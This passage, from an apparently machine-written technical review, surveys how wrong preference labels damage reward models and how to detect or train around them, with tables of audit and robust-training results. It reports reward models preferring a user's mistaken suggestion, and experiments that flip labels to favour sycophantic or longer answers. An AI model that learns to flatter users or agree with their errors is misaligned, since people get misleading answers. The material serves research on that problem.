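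| Labels already wrong | Margin with no added swaps | Margin with 20% added swaps | Swap rate that halves the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 1.31 | 11% |
| 25% | 1.05 | 0.59 | 23% |

The noisier data produce smaller margins at every swap rate, so predictions get close to 50% sooner. But those margins have already lost most of their size, and halving what remains takes more swaps. A developer who ranked datasets by ED50 could therefore choose the one with the worst labels.

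Response curves also can't distinguish wrong labels from real disagreement. A pair with no errors and 74% agreement has the same curve as the pair in the second row. Near-ties could therefore explain at least part of what Shen and colleagues saw in HH-RLHF.

### Audits for systematic biases

A reward model's scores are easy to correlate with surface features. Wu did this for 13 features, including length, punctuation and list items. But a correlation with length may only mean that longer answers contain more useful information, and it can even have the wrong sign.

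*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for length bias with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. Several leading reward models were less likely to choose the correct answer over the incorrect one when the correct answer was wordy. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalized length too much in this test. Yet its scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.27 with response length, which alone would suggest that it overvalues length.

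Fein and colleagues audited five reward models and found other biases in all of them. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think," accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Moving the correct answer to a different position among the options changed the results by 2 to 28%.

They also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model had answered correctly without one. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Three of the five models came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. The same labels can therefore lead to different levels of bias.

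In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than 50%.

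The human judgments are essential to this test because without them, the preference for lists would look like the models' worst bias. The models scored responses formatted as lists higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred the lists too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases.

An audit can find a bias without showing that wrong labels caused it. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, labelers had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Correct labels could produce an imbalance this slight if better answers used more technical terms. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to the language model a reward model starts from. To show that particular labels caused a bias, a developer would have to correct them, retrain with several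 seeds, and check whether the bias shrinks.

Most audits also test only for biases that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find unknown ones by generating possible explanations for a reward model's choices and editing responses to test those explanations. From 50 pairs scored by one model, it identified six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A sample that small could easily miss a bias that affects only a few kinds of prompt.

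### Requirements and blind spots

For a developer with only one reward model, the most useful combination is probably a few hundred expert labels and a set of rewritten pairs for each suspected bias.

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | A trusted reference model and labeled test pairs | A small net loss of accuracy | Shrunken margins, errors shared with the test labels, seed effects |
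| Two-sample test | Several models trained on each set of labels | A difference in learned preferences beyond seed effects | Which set is better, errors common to both, shrunken margins |
| Margin distribution | One model and labeled test pairs | A general loss of confidence | Whether the cause is wrong labels, hard pairs or scale |
| Ties test | One model and questions with several right answers | Arbitrary preferences as large as real ones | The cause, and damage on open-ended questions |
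| Accuracy by category | Enough labeled pairs in each category | Losses that an average hides | Errors shared with the test labels, small changes in small categories |
| Correlation with length | One model's scores | A possible reliance on length | Whether length or quality explains the scores |
| Response curve | Repeated training with added swaps | Labels with a weak signal | Whether the cause is wrong labels or near-ties |
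| Expert-labeled test set | A few hundred reliable judgments | Errors shared by the training and ordinary test labels | Small random losses, questions on which experts disagree |
| Audit with rewritten pairs | Controlled edits, and correct answers or human judgments | A specific bias and its size | Biases nobody tested for, and whether labels caused them |

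## Finding wrong labels and training despite them

A developer who knows that a reward model is damaged still has to find the labels responsible or train in a way that limits their effect. Both approaches can reduce the harm from scattered errors, but most methods fail when the majority of labels on one kind of pair are wrong, and some increase the harm.

### Reward models that vote on labels

If several reward models still score the rejected response higher after training on a preference label, the label is probably wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) turned this idea into a method. The researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training pairs, and averaged the ten signed margins for each pair.

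In one pair, the user asked for a singer's home address. The chosen response refused, the rejected one gave an address, and the average margin was 9.16. In a pair about exercise, both responses asked what kind of running the user had in mind, and the average margin was 0.003. A pair about studying for a test had an average margin of −5.86, which suggests that its label was wrong.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average. This is close to the error rate that annotator agreement implies for HH-RLHF, but it isn't an estimate of the same thing, because random variation in the scores puts about half of the pairs with equally good responses below zero. GPT-4's judgments on held-out pairs give a better idea of where the errors are. The last column shows what flipping every label in a group would do.

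| Group of 500 pairs | Labels GPT-4 agreed with | Agreement after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average margins | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Highest average margins | 95.6% | 4.4% |

Flipping is clearly worthwhile only for the most negative pairs. For doubtful labels, the researchers also tried softening, which splits each label between the two responses. With m as the margin and α as the share given to the rejected response, the loss becomes

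loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m)

The loss with softened labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss after randomly swapping a share α of the labels. Softening a correct label would therefore not help an ideal model, but it can help a real one because it stops the model from driving the loss to zero by memorising.

These experiments used the errors already in HH-RLHF, not injected ones. The uncorrected reward model scored best on the original validation labels, but its accuracy fluctuated on GPT-4's labels, while models trained on flipped or softened labels were steadier. A developer with only the original validation set would have kept the uncorrected model. After PPO training, GPT-4 clearly preferred the corrected models' answers to harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller. GPT-4 was not used to choose which labels to change, so its judgments are fairly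 independent evidence, though not ground truth.

Voting fails when all the models have learned the same mistake. In the earlier example, 80% of the labels on one kind of pair wrongly favored agreeing with a mistaken user. All ten models would learn that preference, so their votes would support the wrong labels and flag the right ones. Flipping the flagged labels would leave every label on those pairs wrong. Shuffling the training order doesn't help, because every model still learns from the same labels.

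### Influence functions

A small set of trusted pairs can expose errors that the models share. An influence function estimates how the loss on the trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence of a pair = −(gradient of trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss)

The pair's gradient gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters move. The trusted gradient shows how that movement changes the trusted loss. A positive influence means the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set, so its label is suspect.

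*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made influence scores practical to compute for an 8-billion-parameter reward model by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took about 11 hours, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds.

They tested the method on two sets of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs. In one they flipped labels to favor longer responses, and in the other to favor sycophantic ones. The trusted sets contained only pairs in which the better response was shorter or less sycophantic. AUC is the probability that a flipped label looks more suspicious than an unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5.

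| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Trusted pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC using influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC using the model's confidence in each label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped labels also flagged when catching 80% of flips | 34% | 51% |

The confidence method resembles voting with a single model, and its poor results fit the weakness described above. But influence scores are also far from precise. Catching 80% of the length flips (about 790) also flags roughly 4,700 other labels, so only about one flag in seven is a planted error. For sycophancy, it is about one in 16. A developer can use these flags to choose which labels to review, but reversing them all would do more harm than good.

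A check on the original labels was more encouraging. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, judged pairs without knowing the recorded label. With the length set, they found 47 wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious pairs and 13 among 100 random ones. With the sycophancy set, they found 55 and 33. So the method finds real errors, at least near the top of its ranking.

The evidence that correcting the labels produced a better reward model is weaker. In the length experiment, Min and colleagues reversed as many suspicious labels as they had originally flipped. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on pairs where the shorter response was better, but fell from 44.9% to 40.8% on the rest. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.8%. Even the model trained on unaltered labels reached only 49.0%, no better than guessing. In the sycophancy experiment, where the models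 did beat chance, the same correction raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point, measured on only 321 pairs. In both experiments, they had also used some of the test pairs to choose which labels to reverse.

The trusted set has to be free of the error it is used to find. When the trusted pairs were ones where the longer response had won, the AUC for length flips fell to 0.202, so the method tended to rate the planted errors as the most useful labels. Trusted pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of 0.620. A small trusted set was enough, with about 50 pairs for length and about 100 for sycophancy.

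### Auditing labels by hand

Suspicious pairs are the right ones to correct, but only a random sample can show how many labels are wrong overall. In a relabelling audit, reviewers judge such a sample without seeing the recorded labels, and the developer counts the disagreements. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the original labelers, and a share e of the labels is wrong, then

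disagreement = 0.95e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.9e

A 15% error rate appears as 18.5% disagreement, and a 25% error rate as 27.5%. To tell two such batches apart at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the audit needs about 340 pairs from each. It would need about 250 per batch if the reviewers were perfect, and about 660 if they were wrong 15% of the time.

The developer can estimate the error rate by subtracting 0.05 from the disagreement rate and dividing by 0.9. With 340 pairs and a true error rate of 25%, the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way. The formula also assumes that reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. If they are actually wrong 15% of the time, a batch with 15% wrong labels would appear to have almost 23%. Comparing two batches is safer, because the same reviewers distort both estimates in the same way.

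Near-ties make wrong labels harder to count. In the HH-RLHF check, reviewers called 8% to 18% of pairs a tie. Forcing reviewers to choose would make many of these pairs look mislabeled.

### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Once an audit has supplied an error rate, training can allow for it. The robust DPO method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replaces the ordinary loss ℓ(m) with

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

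where ε is the error rate. For a pair with a margin of 1.5, the ordinary loss is 0.20 if the label is right and 1.70 if it is swapped. At an error rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.30 and 2.20. Four right labels for every wrong one then average 0.20, exactly the loss on a correct label.

For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). The extra term rewards larger margins, which reverses the shrinkage that swaps cause. With unlimited labels, an ideal model would recover its original margins at any error rate below 50%, so its margin would have no halving point. But repairing the margin, which is what ED50 measures, doesn't recover any of the lost information, so with a limited number of labels the order of close responses would remain as uncertain as before.

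The corrected loss also has no lower bound, so a network that memorises its training pairs can keep lowering it by increasing its margins in favor of the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the exact share of labels they had flipped, and it still did no better than plain DPO. The table shows win rates against a reference response.

| Training loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
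|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| All labels softened | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Logistic and sigmoid mixed (ROPO) | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

One possible reason is that the flip rate doesn't count errors already in the data. If the total error rate in HH-RLHF was 45% after 40% of the labels were flipped, a full correction would have to be twice as strong. Another possible reason is that restoring the size of the margins may make little difference to the policy, since changing β has a similar effect.

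### Symmetric losses

The ramp and sigmoid losses in the table don't require the developer to know the error rate. Both are symmetric, so ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant, K. The sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + e^m), and its constant is 1. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

Errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the scores that minimise it are the same as with correct labels.

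For example, when the better response in a pair scores 1.5 higher than the other, a wrong label under the logistic loss produces a gradient about four and a half times as large as a right label does. Under the sigmoid loss, both gradients have a magnitude of 0.15, so the more numerous right labels prevail.

The drawback of the sigmoid loss is that an ideal model trained with it would enlarge the margin without limit on any pair where one response has a majority, whether that majority is 51% or 99%. The mean reward margin, and so the ED50, would be meaningless for such a model.

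With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat plain DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. But it also won by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no flips, so about half of the advantage does not come from the injected errors. That half may come from errors already in the datasets, or the sigmoid loss may suit these tasks. The ramp loss had no real advantage on HH-RLHF at 40%. On the digit-comparison task, its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 82.2% as the flip rate rose to 30%, then to 70.8% at 40%, so the ramp loss delayed the steep decline but did not prevent it.

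Nishimori and colleagues' theory assumes that the chance of a labeling error doesn't depend on the content of the pair. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since people are more likely to mislabel pairs of similar responses. The labels they flipped were also all chosen at random.

### A separate error term for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let the model treat individual labels as exceptions. Their method, R³M, adds an adjustable term δ to each pair's margin:

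P(recorded label) = σ(m + δ)

A positive δ explains a surprising label without changing the scores. Training charges a penalty of λ times the size of δ, so most of these terms stay at zero. For a given margin, the best value is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

With λ at 0.5, a label that contradicts the model by 1.5 points gets a δ of 1.5 and pushes on the scores with a force of 0.5 instead of 0.82. No label can push with a force greater than λ. R³M therefore limits the influence of labels that look wrong but doesn't remove it, and it also limits the influence of correct labels on pairs the model has misjudged.

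The method's guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. A constant error rate breaks this condition, because doubling the data then doubles the errors. The guarantee is therefore better suited to data in which a few annotators mislabel on purpose than to data in which annotators consistently get a fifth of the labels wrong.

Unlike most work on noise-robust training, the paper includes a test on unmodified human labels. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on a set of summaries, then used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the outputs after training with those of the starting model.

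| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| DPO after filtering out low-margin pairs | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

R³M gained just over four points on both tasks. With 800 test prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about three and a half points, so the gains are promising but not certain. R³M still outperformed plain DPO when the researchers flipped another 10 or 20% of the labels.

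Only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs had a nonzero δ. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summaries have noisier labels. But λ largely determines how many terms are nonzero, and 1.2% is far below any plausible error rate for HH-RLHF.

They also trained simulated robots on three tasks, with three kinds of label error at three levels each. R³M did better on average than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations. In the exception, only 6.25% of labels were wrong, and ordinary training reached 94% of the return from the true reward while R³M reached 90%.

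The hardest setting reversed the labels on the quarter of pairs with the largest true difference in reward. Ordinary training then reached 9%, 21% and 8% of the return from the true reward on the three tasks, and R³M reached 21%, 26% and 16%. R³M helped a little, but neither method learned much. The result supports the suspicion that errors on clear pairs do the most harm to a policy, although robot movements differ greatly from written answers.

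### Estimating error rates from trusted labels

The CleanRM method that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2026 estimates a different error rate for each item. It works on single responses that people have marked good or bad, and the researchers leave preference pairs to future work. For each response, μ is the chance that a good response gets a bad mark, and ν is the chance that a bad one gets a good mark. The loss for a response marked good is

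corrected loss = ((1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad) / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν both equal ε, this has the same form as robust DPO's correction.

A small network estimates the two rates for each response and uses the estimates to correct the labels. It adjusts the estimates until the corrected labels match trusted labels on similar responses. The trusted labels made up 5% of the training data, or roughly 1,800 for the HelpSteer dataset.

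The researchers treated each dataset's original ratings as correct and injected errors at rates that varied between responses. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
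| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of CleanRM's improvement came from letting the error rate vary. Its lead over two other 2026 methods, SelectiveRM and TrainRef, is modest, and several competitors had lower average absolute error on every dataset. In a separate test on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels wrong, CleanRM's R² stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the usual trusted marks.

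Correction also helped far more than a larger model did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, uncorrected training gave an R² of 0.635 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.673 with a 70-billion-parameter one, while CleanRM reached 0.776 with the smaller model. Correction improved policies too, raising Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.665 with the uncorrected reward to 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

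The comparison may overstate the gain for an ordinary reward model. Training could run for up to 600 passes over the data, which gives the model far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than the single pass that Wu used. The experiments also do not test errors that real annotators made.

### Regularisation and filtering

Two ordinary safeguards against overfitting did not remove the need for special methods when Gao and colleagues tried them on policies trained with noisy labels. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes hurt, and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the policies significantly worse.

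Removing doubtful pairs worked better for some types of noise. The researchers used the gold scores to calculate the probability that one response was better than the other, and kept only pairs where that probability exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 consistently improved policies trained with stochastic or Gaussian noise, even though it discarded more than half the data. Those types of noise mostly mislabel near-ties, which the filter removes. Filtering can't lower the rate of random flips, so it only wasted data when the noise was of that type. A threshold of 0.99 discarded too much data to help with any type of noise.

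Developers have no gold model to supply the confidence scores. Bukharin and colleagues' filtered DPO result is closer to practice because the scores came from a model trained on the same noisy labels. Filtering raised the win rate by almost five points on summaries but lowered it by almost five points on dialogue.

### The limit that remains

When label errors are random, the better methods make performance fall more slowly as the error rate rises. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss with 40% of labels flipped did about as well as plain DPO with none flipped. This added tolerance is useful, but it doesn't change the error rate at which the labels stop carrying information.

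No method can move that point using only the original labels. Suppose that 80% of the labels on some kind of pair favor response A. Labelers may prefer A and make errors 20% of the time, or they may prefer B and make errors 80% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the two cases, they produce identical data, and any loss function gives the same result for both. Robust DPO and symmetric losses avoid the problem by assuming that most labels are correct.

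Trusted labels can reveal that most labels on one kind of pair are wrong, but CleanRM doesn't fully use them for this. Its theory requires the error rates μ and ν to add up to less than 1, so it doesn't cover responses that annotators mislabel 80% of the time in both directions. Influence functions have no such restriction and could flag those labels. But the trusted set must include pairs of that kind, so someone has to suspect the error already or collect trusted labels broadly enough to include it by chance.
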